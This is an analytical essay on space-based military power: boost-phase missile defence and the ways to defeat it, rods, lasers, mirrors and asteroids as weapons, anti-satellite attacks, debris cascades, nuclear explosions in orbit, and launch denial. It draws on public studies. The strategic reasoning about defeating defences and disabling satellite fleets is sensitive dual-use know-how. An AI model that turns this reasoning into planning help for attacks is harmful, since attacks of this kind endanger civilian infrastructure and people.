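The cheapest way to counter interceptors is to build missiles that burn out faster. Garwin estimated in 1990 that a solid-fuelled missile could burn out in 100 seconds if it were only 5% heavier. According to Stein and colleagues, a report to one of the first panels on Reagan's missile defence programme put the shortest possible burn time at 60 seconds, with a loss of less than a fifth of the payload. Russia designed the Topol-M to burn faster than its predecessor, the Topol.

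No number of interceptors at CBO's height of 300 km would be enough against a missile that burns out in 60 seconds. Such a missile burns out roughly 100 km up, so an interceptor would have to travel at least 200 km to reach it. If the defender needs 30 seconds to release the interceptor, only 30 seconds remain. Accelerating at ten times the force of gravity, as the American Physical Society assumes, the interceptor would cover only about 44 km in that time. Cheaper satellites would not change this. Satellites could fly lower, but the air would soon bring them down.

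A laser would avoid the problem because its beam arrives almost at once. Boese's *Congressional Budget Office Projects Missile Defense Costs* cites an earlier CBO estimate that a space-based laser system would cost about $56 billion to $68 billion between 2002 and 2025. An industry that could build large mirrors and power plants in orbit might make lasers practical. The lasers would still need to hold their beams on a small spot for some seconds. An attacker could spin its missiles, give them a heat-resistant coating or launch under thick cloud, which would hide them for part of the climb.

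Attackers can also use cheap rockets without warheads as decoys in the boost phase. These would look much like real missiles for the first minute or two, so the defence would have to shoot at them or risk ignoring a real missile. Stein and colleagues suggest that China could regularly launch research rockets that resemble a missile's first stage in infrared, so that an automated system would use up its interceptors in peacetime. An attacker could also give each warhead its own small engine, so that the missile can scatter them as soon as its main engines stop. Russia tested this in 2017.

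A country can preserve its deterrent by building more missiles as long as they cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. If satellites became a hundred times cheaper and missiles did not, CBO's system would cost about $740 million for each $20 million missile it had to stop, so the leader would have to spend about 37 times as much as its rival. No country could do this today, but a state that had outgrown the rest of the world might. Its rivals would probably also have robots, which would make their missiles cheaper too.

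An attacker could also open a gap in the constellation by firing from its silos first to use up the interceptors overhead, then launching from trucks farther along the satellites' path. The second launch would have to come quickly, because replacements would arrive within about 200 seconds, and Stein and colleagues note that the defender could reduce the gap by using several orbital tracks. Destroying the satellites directly might be cheaper. A 1990 study at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory estimated that small missiles fired from the ground would have a cost advantage of about 40 to one over undefended Brilliant Pebbles.

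Some weapons never rise high enough for interceptors in orbit to reach them. Cruise missiles stay in the atmosphere, often close to the ground. The American Physical Society also lists short-range missiles fired from ships near the coast and nuclear-armed underwater drones. Russia has developed one such drone, Poseidon, to cross an ocean and explode near a coastal city. Satellites could help spot some of these weapons, but the leader would have to stop them with aircraft, ships and ground-based interceptors along its whole coastline.

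## What could be done to targets on Earth from space?

A shield would protect its owner but would not coerce anyone else. To do that, the leader could rely on the nuclear missiles it probably already has, or strike the ground from space. Strategists and astronomers have written about dropping heavy rods from orbit, burning targets with lasers, steering asteroids into the Earth, and blocking or concentrating sunlight.

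### Where the energy comes from

A kilogram at orbital speed carries about 30 megajoules, about seven times as much as a kilogram of TNT, so an object that kept its speed all the way down would need no explosive. But a rocket has to supply that energy first. By the rocket equation, it burns about 14 kg of propellant for every kilogram it puts into low orbit, counting its own empty tanks and engines, and this releases about 140 megajoules. An attacker launching from Earth therefore uses nearly five times the energy the object has in orbit, and the object loses some of that energy to the air on its way down.

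Nuclear weapons are far more compact than metal projectiles dropped from orbit. A 100-kiloton warhead, an ordinary size today, weighs at most a few hundred kilograms and releases as much energy as 14,000 tonnes of metal falling at orbital speed, which is more than four times the mass the world launched in 2025.

Industry in space would change this because its material is already up there. Throwing a kilogram off the Moon takes 2.8 megajoules. The Earth's gravity then speeds it up to about 11 km per second, so it arrives with about 60 megajoules. Around 7,000 tonnes of lunar rock would match the 100-kiloton warhead, and an industry of millions of tonnes could easily spare that. An asteroid that hits the Earth at a typical 20 km per second carries even more energy, about 200 megajoules per kilogram, and changing its course in advance can take less than a thousandth of one percent of that.

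But a weapon also has to arrive in time, hit the right place and do something that missiles can't already do.

### Rods

*Space Weapons Earth Wars* (Preston, Johnson and colleagues, 2002), a RAND study for the US Air Force, is the fullest public assessment and argues neither for nor against space weapons. Its example of a falling rod is a metre-long tungsten rod weighing about 100 kg. If the rod kept all its orbital energy, it would hit with the energy of about 700 kg of TNT, less than the explosive in two 2,000-pound aircraft bombs. The Hiroshima bomb released about 20,000 times as much, so popular comparisons between rods and nuclear weapons are badly wrong.

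A rod damages a narrow area to a depth of a few metres. Preston and colleagues think rods would work against large ships, missile silos, aircraft shelters and tall buildings, but not against runways, long low buildings or deep bunkers.

To keep its speed and accuracy, a rod has to fall almost vertically. From low orbit this would require a great many rods, so Preston and colleagues prefer higher orbits, with about six rods in space for each target and two to three hours between the order and the impact. Placing one rod in orbit and bringing it down takes about as much effort as launching a large intercontinental missile. An ordinary guided weapon in a re-entry capsule would be quicker, taking 10 to 30 minutes (the study's chapters give different figures), and could chase moving vehicles, but it would be easier to shoot down because it has to slow down first.

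A long-range missile reaches its target in about half an hour and needs no spares in orbit. Rods would be very hard to intercept, but so are missile warheads. Preston and colleagues find that the main advantage of rods over missiles is that a rival would be less likely to mistake a rod for a nuclear attack, provided it believed the satellites carried no nuclear weapons. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids nuclear weapons in orbit but allows rods.

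The study concluded that the United States had little use for rods, since its aircraft and ships could already hit the same targets. It suggested that a few dozen might appeal to a country that wanted to threaten American aircraft carriers without building a navy to match, and named India and China as countries with the necessary skills. China has since built truck-launched ballistic missiles for that purpose. In 2007 SpaceNews reported on a cost study that found that, for most purposes, weapons based on Earth would work about as well as space weapons and cost less.

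Cheap launch or lunar factories would weaken the argument about cost. The Moon has very little tungsten, but it could supply the fuel and the satellites that carry the rods. At six rods per target, covering China's 320 new silos would take about 1,900 rods, or 190 tonnes of tungsten. The rods would still take a long time to fall, so China could see them coming and launch its missiles first.

A country attacked with rods dropped from orbit would see them coming only if it was watching the right part of the sky. The rocket burn that starts a rod's descent lasts perhaps a fifth as long as a missile's launch. Preston and colleagues estimate that detecting this burn reliably would take about two dozen satellites, compared with three to six to watch the whole globe for missile launches. A country without such satellites might have less than a minute's warning, starting when the rod entered the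 atmosphere.

### Lasers and power beams

Clouds would interfere with lasers aimed at the ground, as they would with lasers aimed at missiles, and some wavelengths never reach the ground even on a clear day. Preston and colleagues think orbital lasers could damage only thin-skinned or flammable targets, such as fuel tanks, fuel trucks, aircraft in flight and missiles on their launchers.

In one study's main example, 24 satellites orbit about 1,250 km up, and a laser can destroy about three missiles from a salvo, using 500 to 750 kg of chemical fuel. The study expects destroying a vulnerable target on the ground to take a similar amount of fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists' 2005 report *The Physics of Space Security* found that lasers were still far too weak for this, but that there was no fundamental limit on their power. A large space industry would remove much of the cost by running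 the lasers on sunlight, so that they needed no fuel deliveries.

Missile trucks are thin-skinned too. A laser overhead could hit one as soon as a sensor found it, so the truck would have no time to drive away, as it could from an incoming warhead. Preston and colleagues conclude that trucks and submarines protect a nuclear force as well against space weapons as against missiles. That seems right for submarines, but their list of laser targets is a reason to doubt it for trucks, at least in clear weather. A truck's crew could respond by waiting for cloud or making smoke.

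A power satellite is a poor weapon by comparison. NASA's two-gigawatt design would spread its beam over nearly 30 square kilometres, at about a tenth the strength of noon sunlight. That exceeds the safety limit for people living there but would not start fires. The transmitter is too narrow to focus the beam much more tightly.

### Mirrors and shades

The idea of burning cities with reflected sunlight is about a century old. In 1945 American magazines reported that German scientists had planned a mirror of about nine square kilometres, some 8,200 km up. It would not have worked, because the Sun is a disc half a degree wide in the sky and its light spreads after leaving any mirror. From that height the spot would have been at least 76 km across, and the mirror would have added about a five-hundredth of ordinary sunshine.

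Mirrors in lower orbits light a smaller spot, about 5 km wide from 550 km up. Matching the noon sun there would take a mirror as wide as the spot. Starting fires might take ten times that mirror area, all of it above the target at once. Because most mirrors would be out of range at any moment, the whole fleet would need at least 5,000 square kilometres of mirror. A mature space industry could build that, but clouds would block the light, and lasers would do the same job with far less equipment.

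Blocking sunlight would take even more material. The natural place for a shade is the Lagrange point between the Earth and the Sun, about 1.5 million km from Earth. Dimming the Sun by 1% from there would take about 1.5 million square kilometres of shade. If the shade were made of film weighing 10 grams per square metre, it would weigh 15 million tonnes and take nearly 5,000 years to launch at the 2025 rate. By the same reasoning as for waste heat, the Earth would eventually cool by between 0.7 and 2 °C.

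The owner could not aim the shade at an enemy. At that distance, even a small object casts a blurred shadow about 14,000 km wide, wider than the Earth. A shade in low orbit could darken a single region, but it would pass over in seconds. Lyndon Johnson warned that the masters of space could cause droughts, but the closest they could come is threatening everyone at once, including the owner's own farms.

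A Dyson swarm inside the Earth's orbit would dim the Earth even if nobody intended it, just as it would shade a rival's collectors. By a simple estimate, blocking a tenth of the Sun's light would cool the Earth by more than 7 °C, and the last ice age was only about 6 °C colder than recent centuries. The swarm's owner could leave gaps, or use mirrors to send back the half a billionth of the Sun's output that the Earth needs. Everyone on Earth would then depend on the owner for daylight, which would give the owner much more power over them than selling them electricity would. But an industry that started at one gigawatt and doubled every year would take about 55 years to capture a tenth of the Sun's output, so this leverage would come far too late to create the lead.

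### The deflection dilemma

Dandridge Cole, the engineer behind the Panama theory, was writing about asteroids as weapons in the early 1960s. The astronomers Sagan and Ostro made the best-known version of the argument in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994). They argued that any technology that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push a harmless one towards it.

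By one estimate, an asteroid about 1.5 km wide would strike with the energy of 100,000 megatons of TNT, ruin agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. Such an impact happens once every few hundred thousand years, so the risk in the next century is one in a few thousand. Sagan and Ostro thought the yearly risk of someone misusing deflection technology to cause an impact was unknown but probably much higher than the natural risk, because "madmen exist" and sometimes govern powerful states. Astronomers would probably find a dangerous asteroid decades before it hit, so governments could safely wait until then to develop a way to deflect it, but comets from the outer solar system might give only a few months' warning.

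This is a sensible argument about priorities, but half of it rests on a guess about how likely a ruler is to direct an asteroid at Earth, which nobody can measure. NASA tested deflection anyway in 2022, when its DART spacecraft hit a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger companion by about half an hour. Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits* raised the dilemma again in response.

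Sagan and Ostro estimated that, of the 100 or so kilometre-wide asteroids then discovered, one a century would pass close enough for an attacker to deflect it into the Earth. At that rate, the 900 or so that astronomers now think exist would provide about one a decade. Smaller asteroids are much more common. Preston and colleagues estimated that an attacker willing to wait a month or two could regularly find one that would hit with the force of a nuclear weapon, from tens of kilotons to many megatons.

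They still thought asteroids would be "of only academic interest" to nuclear states. The impact would come months after the decision, by which time the attacker's government might have fallen or changed its mind. The equipment would cost at least ten times as much as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A country that wanted weapons of mass destruction could get others far more cheaply.

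### Asteroids in a settled solar system

Deudney thinks the danger grows once people live and work beyond the Earth, because moving asteroids would then be routine. In *Dark Skies*, he warns of "planetoid bombs" millions of times more destructive than all nuclear weapons. By Sagan and Ostro's figures, an asteroid would have to be nearly 50 km wide to be even a million times as powerful as today's arsenals, which total roughly 3,000 megatons. No known asteroid that comes near the Earth is that large, though some in the main belt are. Much smaller ones could still end civilisation, so the exaggeration doesn't refute Deudney's argument.

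His stronger point is that a ruler on Earth who caused a global winter would suffer from it too, but a settlement on Mars would not. The settlement would also be closer to the asteroid belt and would depend on the skills needed to move asteroids. Bowen, who disagrees with parts of the book, accepts that even a fairly small asteroid could destroy cities if someone deflected it toward Earth, on purpose or by accident.

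Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, written for philanthropists in 2024, argues that asteroids would remain bad weapons. Each works only once, destroys friend and foe alike, and is hard to hide. Even at about 107 km per second, faster than nearly all asteroids, one would need more than three weeks to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth. Defence would also be easier than attack, because making an asteroid miss the Earth is easier than making it hit. The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* adds that any serious programme to protect the Earth would track large asteroids and notice if someone had moved one. It also predicts that miners will process asteroids where they are and send home only refined products, so mining might not teach anyone to aim them.

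These replies are convincing when attacker and defender have similar equipment. But pushing an asteroid back requires spacecraft that can reach it in time, and a leader far ahead in space might be the only one to have them. Its rivals could still try to hit the asteroid with adapted nuclear missiles, but Preston and colleagues warn that in the last few days before impact this might only break it up and spread the damage. RAND's argument about cost is also weaker in this case, because the equipment it described is much the same as what a space industry would build anyway to use lunar materials and generate power.

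Warning is the best remaining protection. An asteroid deliberately put on course for the Earth would give months to a few years of warning, much less than the decades astronomers expect for a natural one. Astronomers have found about 95% of asteroids wider than a kilometre and can check whether these are still on their predicted orbits. They have found fewer than half of those wider than 140 metres, and only a small fraction of those a few tens of metres across, which can still destroy a city.

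### What this adds to nuclear missiles

| Weapon | Time from order to effect | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear missile | 15–40 minutes | Most of the flight |
| Guided weapon from orbit | 10–30 minutes | Minutes, if anyone sees the descent begin |
| Rod | 2–3 hours | Hours for a state with the right satellites, otherwise under a minute |
| Laser | Seconds, once overhead | None, though the satellite's passes are predictable |
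| Asteroid | Months to years | Months to years, if astronomers check its orbit |
| Sunshade | Years | Years |

A state with nuclear missiles would gain little from any weapon in the table against a rival that also has nuclear weapons. It can already destroy the rival's cities within an hour. The threat of retaliation, mostly from submarines, deters it, and none of these weapons can find a submarine. Lasers are the most useful addition because they might help in a first strike against missile trucks.

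A nuclear state could already devastate a rival that has no nuclear weapons, but such rivals rarely believe it would. A threat to sink a ship or burn a fuel depot would be more credible. The United States can already do both with aircraft and cruise missiles, so weapons in space would add more for a leader that lacked foreign bases and a strong navy. Even then, precise strikes from a safe distance would not let it occupy a country or make its people obey, as the United States found in Afghanistan.

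Weapons in orbit would matter most after the leader had built a shield that could stop nuclear retaliation. It could then sink a nuclear-armed rival's fleet or burn its air defences without expecting to lose its own cities, and could show its power without killing millions of people. But most of the advantage would come from the shield, because a leader safe from retaliation could already coerce its rivals with its existing missiles and aircraft.

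## Could weaker rivals destroy industry in orbit?

The shields, lasers and power stations a leader might build in orbit would be useful only if they survived an attack. Satellites are fragile and follow predictable paths, and those in low orbit pass a few hundred kilometres above the leader's rivals. A nuclear-armed state far weaker than the leader could probably wreck most of them. Attacks take longer and become harder with distance, and very few states could attack anything beyond the Moon.

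### Ways to attack a satellite

Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers 13 countries that are developing anti-satellite weapons, including Iran and North Korea. The United States, Russia and China have the largest arsenals, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026).

The most direct weapon is a missile that climbs into a satellite's path and collides with it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*, a missile that can carry a payload 2,000 km across the Earth can, as a rule of thumb, carry it about 1,000 km straight up. North Korea has flown a long-range missile more than 7,000 km up, so it can reach any height in low orbit. It has not shown that it can steer a warhead into a target crossing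 its path at nearly 8 km per second. The United States, Russia, China and India have each shown this by hitting one of their own satellites.

A co-orbital weapon enters orbit before approaching its target. Chinese satellites have made increasingly sophisticated close approaches to other satellites in geostationary orbit, according to CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*. An American company used a spacecraft to move another satellite in 2020, and China did the same in 2022, according to The Straits Times. A craft that can tow a dead satellite to a safer orbit can also push a working one out of position, so an owner may not recognise an attack until it has begun.

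Lasers on the ground can blind a satellite's cameras, but they are less effective against more distant satellites. A beam from a one-metre mirror is about 2.4 metres wide at 1,000 km and nearly 90 metres wide at geostationary height, where it is about 1,300 times less intense. Distance gives less protection against jamming, which hides a signal in noise, because a jammer near the owner's ground station is no farther from the satellite than the station is. Narrow beams and laser links are better defences against jamming.

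Cyberattacks can reach a satellite through its control software or ground equipment, and Secure World Foundation notes that some geostationary communications satellites do not encrypt their data. It finds that armies have used only non-destructive weapons against satellites in active conflicts. No state has fired a missile at another state's satellite.

### What the tests left behind

The missile tests show how much damage a single hit does and how long the damage lasts. The table's figures come from the Federation of American Scientists, *Investigating the risks of debris-generating ASAT tests in the presence of megaconstellations* (Thiele and Boley, 2021) and *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit* (Lewis and Kessler), except the fall times for the 2008 and 2021 tests, which come from tracking records.

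| Test | Height | Tracked fragments | How long they stay up |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1985 | 525 km | 285 | All fell within about 15 years |
| China, 2007 | 860 km | More than 3,500 | Many for decades or centuries |
| United States, 2008 | About 250 km | About 175 | All fell within two years |
| India, 2019 | 283 km | 129 | Most fell within months |
| Russia, 2021 | 485 km | More than 1,500 | Most fell within about two years |

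Air drag removes fragments from orbit, but the air thins quickly with height. A fragment in a circular orbit below 300 km falls within days or weeks. At 400 km it lasts about a year, above 600 km many years, and above 800 km decades or centuries. In geostationary orbit there is no air to bring it down. But a collision throws some pieces upwards. Four months after the Indian test, 57 tracked fragments were still in orbit, and the highest climbed to 1,730 km on each orbit.

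By the 2026 count, such tests had produced 6,904 tracked fragments, of which 2,773 were still in orbit. The 2021 test had the clearest effect on a working constellation. David reports that in the following six months, Starlink satellites made 6,873 manoeuvres to avoid collisions, more than 1,700 of them because of debris from that test. *Anti-satellite weapon tests to disrupt large satellite constellations* (Boley and Byers, 2024) discusses the possibility of a state deliberately disrupting a rival's constellation by blowing up its own satellite nearby and calling it a test.

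Such debris would hit few satellites directly. Thiele and Boley simulated the Indian test with 65,000 satellites in low orbit and found a 28% chance that a fragment of 1 cm or more, large enough to disable a satellite, would strike one. The chance was 2% for a fragment of 10 cm or more, which could shatter a satellite. A simpler model of the breakup, which kept fragments in orbit longer, gave chances of 94% and 5%.

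### The Kessler cascade

Fragments from one collision can cause others. If new fragments form faster than the air removes them, the amount of debris keeps growing by itself. This is called a Kessler cascade, after Donald Kessler, the NASA scientist who described it with a colleague in 1978. At 10 km per second, a 600-gram fragment can shatter a 750-kilogram satellite. Lewis and Kessler estimate that a typical breakup produces about 112 fragments large enough to destroy another satellite of the same weight.

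Their condition for a cascade comes down to the number of further breakups that the fragments from each breakup cause:

R = N × σ × V × F

N is the number of satellites and spent rocket stages between a given height and 1,020 km. σ is the area of each that a fragment could hit, about 18 square metres, and V is the average speed at which they meet, about 7.5 km per second. F is the density of dangerous fragments from one breakup, added up over the time they stay in orbit. Thinner air keeps fragments up longer, which raises F. The amount of debris eventually levels off if R is below 1 and grows without limit if R is 1 or more.

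With the satellites in orbit in March 2025, R was close to or above 1 at nearly all heights between 520 and 1,000 km. A cascade may already have begun, but it would be a very slow weapon. At R = 1, the fragments of one satellite would on average destroy one more, whose fragments would destroy another, and each step could take up to 15 years at 525 km. Lewis and Kessler also leave out avoidance manoeuvres, because they doubt how well these work. Rao and Rondina (2022), in *The Economics of Orbit Use*, include the incentives of companies launching satellites and find that a cascade could make orbits unusable as early as 2040 or as late as 2184. The date depends mostly on how readily debris produces more debris.

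An attacker might get faster results by stopping satellites from steering. Operators now depend on constant manoeuvring, and Starlink satellites made 148,696 avoidance manoeuvres between June and November 2025, about one every two minutes. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) calculates how soon a collision could follow if all manoeuvres stopped, for example after a solar storm or a software failure. This measure, called the CRASH Clock, fell from 164 days in January 2018 to 5.5 days in June 2025 and 2.5 days in May 2026. At the latest value, the chance of a possible collision within a day of manoeuvres stopping is one in three.

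The clock counts two satellites passing within 10 metres of each other as a possible collision, since large solar panels could touch at that distance. Narrower limits raise the June 2025 figure from 5.5 days to 23. Even if every counted approach were a collision, one every 2.5 days would mean about 146 a year, which would destroy fewer than 300 of some 16,000 satellites. Fragments would disable more, but most of the fleet would still be there a year later, and the owner would have had that year to regain control. Thiele and colleagues compare a major collision to an oil spill and say satellites could keep operating afterwards, at higher risk.

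### A nuclear explosion in orbit

A nuclear weapon could disable satellites in low orbit within weeks, while a cascade of collisions would take decades. On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 km above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. It damaged street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion in a belt around the planet, which irradiated satellites each time they passed through it. Over the following months, about a third of the satellites then in low orbit failed, including Britain's first. Telstar, which relayed television across the Atlantic, was launched the day after the test and also failed.

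A much smaller weapon might be enough. A 2001 Pentagon study estimated that a 10 to 20 kiloton explosion 125 to 300 km up could, within weeks to months, disable every low-orbit satellite that lacked special protection. North Korea has tested more powerful weapons and has missiles that fly far higher. Its missiles' inaccuracy would not matter because the weapon would not need to hit anything.

American officials said in February 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon for use in orbit, but had not deployed it (the suspected programme is covered in Secure World Foundation's *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*, 2025). Russia denied this. Arab News' *US troops must prepare to fight around the moon* reports that Russia then vetoed a United Nations resolution, proposed by the United States and Japan, that would have called on all countries not to develop or deploy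 nuclear weapons in space, and that Russia's own proposal to ban all weapons in space also failed. Scientists at a Chinese military laboratory calculated that a fairly large nuclear explosion near the edge of space could create a temporary cloud of radiation that would quickly damage many low satellites, according to The War Zone's *Chinese Nuclear Anti-Satellite Study Highlights Problem Of Countering Starlink-Like Constellations*.

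Shielding and radiation-resistant chips can protect satellites, and some military satellites already have them. But shielding is heavy. A millimetre of extra glass over a solar panel weighs 2.5 kg per square metre, which would more than triple the weight of the light panels in the earlier calculations. A leader that made its satellites from lunar material could add this weight much more easily than one that launched them from Earth.

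A shield of interceptors could in principle stop the warhead on its way up. But the warhead has to climb only about 125 km, so the defender would have about as little time as against a fast-burning missile.

### One missile against one satellite

The attacker comes out ahead if a shot costs it less than it costs the owner. The ratio is

exchange ratio = n × p × C / M

where M is the cost of the missile, p its chance of hitting, n the number of satellites each hit destroys and C the cost of replacing one. Suppose that a missile costs $10 million, about what the one used in the 2008 American test cost, that it always hits, and that it destroys one satellite.

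| Target | Cost to replace | Exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Large spy satellite | $1 billion or more | 100 or more |
| Golden Dome interceptor, by CBO's estimate | $22 million | 2.2 |
| Orbital data centre, 250 kilowatts | About $9 million | 0.9 |
| Starlink satellite | About $2 million | 0.2 |
| Interceptor a hundred times cheaper | $220,000 | 0.02 |

The data-centre figure is Forethought's estimate of the cost over five years, with launch at $100 per kilogram. The Starlink figure is based on $1 million to build a 600-kilogram satellite and about $0.9 million to launch it.

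Missiles therefore work better against a few valuable satellites than against thousands of cheap ones. Shooting down all 11,041 Starlink satellites would cost at least $110 billion and take thousands of missiles, more than any state has, while replacing the satellites would cost about $22 billion. Debris raises the ratio of replacement cost to attack cost only slowly, because at R = 1 each breakup leads to about one more and each step can take years. A nuclear explosion would shift the advantage to the attacker. If the weapon and its missile cost $100 million and disabled the whole Starlink fleet, the ratio would be about 220.

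Robots that made satellites cheaper would probably make missiles cheaper too, if the attacker had them.

If an industry can quickly replace its satellites, an attacker has to destroy them faster than new ones are launched. SpaceX launched about 3,000 Starlink satellites in 2025, or eight a day, so an attacker would have to fire at least eight missiles a day to keep up with normal launches. In June 2026 Rocket Lab launched a spacecraft for the US Space Force within 17 hours of receiving notice, according to *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit*. An industry that doubles every year grows by about 0.2% a day. If it had a million satellites, an attacker would have to destroy 1,900 a day just to stop it growing, which would cost $19 billion a day with $10 million missiles. But one shot could destroy a young industry that has only one refinery.

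Layered shields like those on the International Space Station can stop debris up to about a centimetre across, but not a missile's warhead. At 10 km per second, a 10-kilogram projectile can shatter a satellite of about 12 tonnes. The same projectile would only punch a hole in a factory of thousands of tonnes, which might keep working if its essential machines were spread out.

Owners can also post armed escorts beside their most valuable satellites, and Secure World Foundation finds growing interest in these "bodyguard" satellites. An escort stays close to the satellite it protects, whereas a missile shield in orbit needs many interceptors because most are out of range at any moment. But if an escort costs as much as a cheap satellite, the owner would do better to build another satellite. Escorts can also be used to attack other satellites.

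In September 2026 the United States said publicly for the first time that it had weapons in orbit. General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, said they could defend American forces against attacks that relied on space. He did not say what they were or how many there were. The Space Force defines their mission to include destructive and non-destructive means, for offence and defence, according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms weapons deployed in orbit; China warns against space 'battlefield'* (2026). China told the United States to stop expanding its military preparations in space, and Russia said space should be free of any weapon. China tested its own orbital weapon on Shiyan-33 the following month.

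### Farther from Earth

| Location | Time for an attack to arrive | Who could make a physical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Low orbit | Minutes | States with suitable missiles, including North Korea if it used a nuclear weapon |
| Geostationary orbit | About five hours for a direct climb, longer for a co-orbital craft | A few powers with large rockets |
| The Moon | About three days | Fewer still |
| Near-Earth asteroids | Months | States with deep-space probes |
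| Main asteroid belt | More than a year | The same states, with more difficulty |

A weapon needs a speed of about 10.3 km per second to climb straight up to geostationary height, while a long-range missile reaches about 7 km per second. The Federation of American Scientists finds that nearly all existing missile-defence interceptors cannot reach that height, although some states allege that others are working on weapons that could. A craft that enters orbit and then approaches its target is the more likely threat, but only the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and Europe have rockets that can put one in geostationary orbit. North Korea and Iran have placed only small satellites in low orbit.

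An attacker can reach the Moon more easily than a miner can, because it doesn't have to land softly. An Israeli lander that crashed there in 2019 cost about $100 million. But it travelled on a SpaceX rocket, and a small power would probably have to buy its launch from the leader it wanted to attack or from one of the leader's main rivals. The damage would also be modest. An object falling to the Moon arrives at about 2.4 km per second, carrying roughly two-thirds as much energy as its own weight in TNT, so a one-tonne probe would release less energy than two large aircraft bombs. A few such hits could destroy a new base but would do little to an industry with many sites buried under lunar soil.

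A nuclear warhead would be more dangerous, but the Moon has no air to carry a blast wave and no strong magnetic field to trap radiation, so the warhead would destroy what was near it rather than a whole industry.

The American military now treats the space between Earth and the Moon, called cislunar space, as a possible battlefield. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in September 2026 that American forces should be ready to fight "from the seabed to cislunar space". Arab News reported that the general in charge of the Space Force's combat units said China was active there and that the Space Force aimed to double to about 25,000 people in five years. No one is publicly known to have a weapon near the Moon.

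NASA's DART spacecraft cost about $325 million and flew for ten months before hitting an asteroid 160 metres wide. An attack on an asteroid mine would also have to hit equipment that could move. A machine that changed its speed by one metre per second a month before impact would be about 2,600 km from where the attacker expected it. The attacker could correct the weapon's course, but only if it noticed the change in time and the weapon had enough fuel.

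An industry's growth protects it even more than its distance does. A weapon on a low-energy path would take about fifteen months to reach the middle of the main asteroid belt. In that time, an industry that doubled every year would grow to 2.4 times its original size, and one that doubled every month would grow to more than 30,000 times its original size. A small power can therefore threaten industry in low orbit but almost nothing beyond it. Even a great power would have trouble destroying a mature asteroid industry's machines faster than they were built.

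### Who would be hurt by the debris

Debris and radiation damage everyone's satellites, so an attacker would also harm itself. The Federation of American Scientists gives this as one reason destructive tests have little military value, and adds that such tests could alienate allies and partners that rely on space. The argument applies well to China, which has more than 1,400 satellites and a crewed space station. Russia has fewer satellites to lose, although its forces use them for navigation, communications and missile warning.

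The argument is weak for North Korea, which has almost no satellites, or for a state that thought it was about to lose its independence. Such a state might prefer an orbit nobody could use to one its enemy controlled, and the debris could also hinder the leader's launches. An attack would still anger uninvolved countries, and if the state set off a nuclear weapon over its own territory, the electrical pulse could damage its power grid. The state could reduce the harm by jamming satellites instead, or by striking only those below about 300 km.

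### Links to the ground

Even if a rival could not reach industry in space, it could reach equipment that the industry depends on. A young industry needs launch sites, chips and spare parts from Earth, and rockets as large as Starship can use only a few pads. Ground stations are easier to replace, and satellites that pass messages to one another by laser can bypass a destroyed station. According to Schiess, a Space Force operator kept working at her console as missiles came in towards her site during the fighting with Iran in 2026. A state without long-range missiles could still attack this equipment through computer networks. Secure World Foundation's 2026 report describes major breaches of the European Space Agency's systems and warns that attackers could reach satellites through the open-source software they use.

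A self-sufficient space industry could survive without supplies from Earth, but the leader would still need receivers and ground stations to sell power or computing there. The leader's government and most of its people would also still be on Earth. A nuclear-armed rival could threaten them even if it could not reach the leader's asteroid mines, at least until the leader had a working shield against nuclear attack. The threat would be credible if the leader attacked the rival or tried to disarm it, but much less credible as a response to one more mine or power station. The leader could therefore keep expanding in small steps without giving its rivals an obvious reason to carry out the threat.

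## Could the leader stop others from leaving Earth?

Preventing others from sending spacecraft off the Earth (launch denial) could turn a small lead into something close to a monopoly. By the head-start formula, if two states' industries both double every year, the one that starts a year early stays twice as large as its rival. If it could then keep the rival from launching anything for ten more years, its lead would grow to eleven years and its industry would be about 2,000 times as large. Meanwhile, the heat ceiling on Earth would limit the rival's industry but not the leader's.

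Havercroft and Duvall's *Critical astropolitics* quotes Deudney's 1983 argument that a country able to control space and block other countries' vehicles "could effectively rule the planet". That seems to overstate the leader's power, because a state confined to the Earth would still have its factories, army and submarines. But its position would get worse every year. A leader could try to confine its rivals by filling low orbit with debris, shooting down rockets, destroying launch sites, or refusing them permission and services.

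### Debris by accident

A Kessler cascade endangers satellites because they stay in low orbit for years. A rocket on its way to the Moon can cross the same region in minutes. Fin Moorhouse worked out how much this matters in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note. His model is

E[C] = n × σ × v × T

E[C] is the expected number of fatal collisions for a rocket, n the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ the rocket's cross-sectional area, v its speed relative to the fragments, and T the time it spends among them. The rocket's chance of getting through without a fatal collision is e^(−E[C]). Moorhouse assumes that the debris is spread evenly between 250 and 1,250 km up, and that a rocket with a cross-section of 100 square metres crosses this region in 500 seconds.

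He estimates that a satellite which never steered would today suffer a fatal collision about once in 1,000 to 10,000 years for each square metre of its cross-section. At that rate, the rocket's risk from satellites is about 5 in 10 million per launch. Rockets fail for other reasons once in every few dozen launches.

Moorhouse then imagines that operators launch 3,000 half-tonne satellites a year for thirty years, and that a cascade of collisions turns all 45,000 tonnes into debris. He also assumes that further collisions break the pieces down to the most dangerous sizes, too small to track but large enough to wreck a spacecraft. On pessimistic assumptions, the expected number of fatal collisions per rocket would be 0.005. With fifty times as much debris it would be 0.25, so about 78% of rockets would get through. Each success would then take an average of 1.28 launches, making it about 28%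 more expensive to leave Earth. He concludes that even this would not close off access to space.

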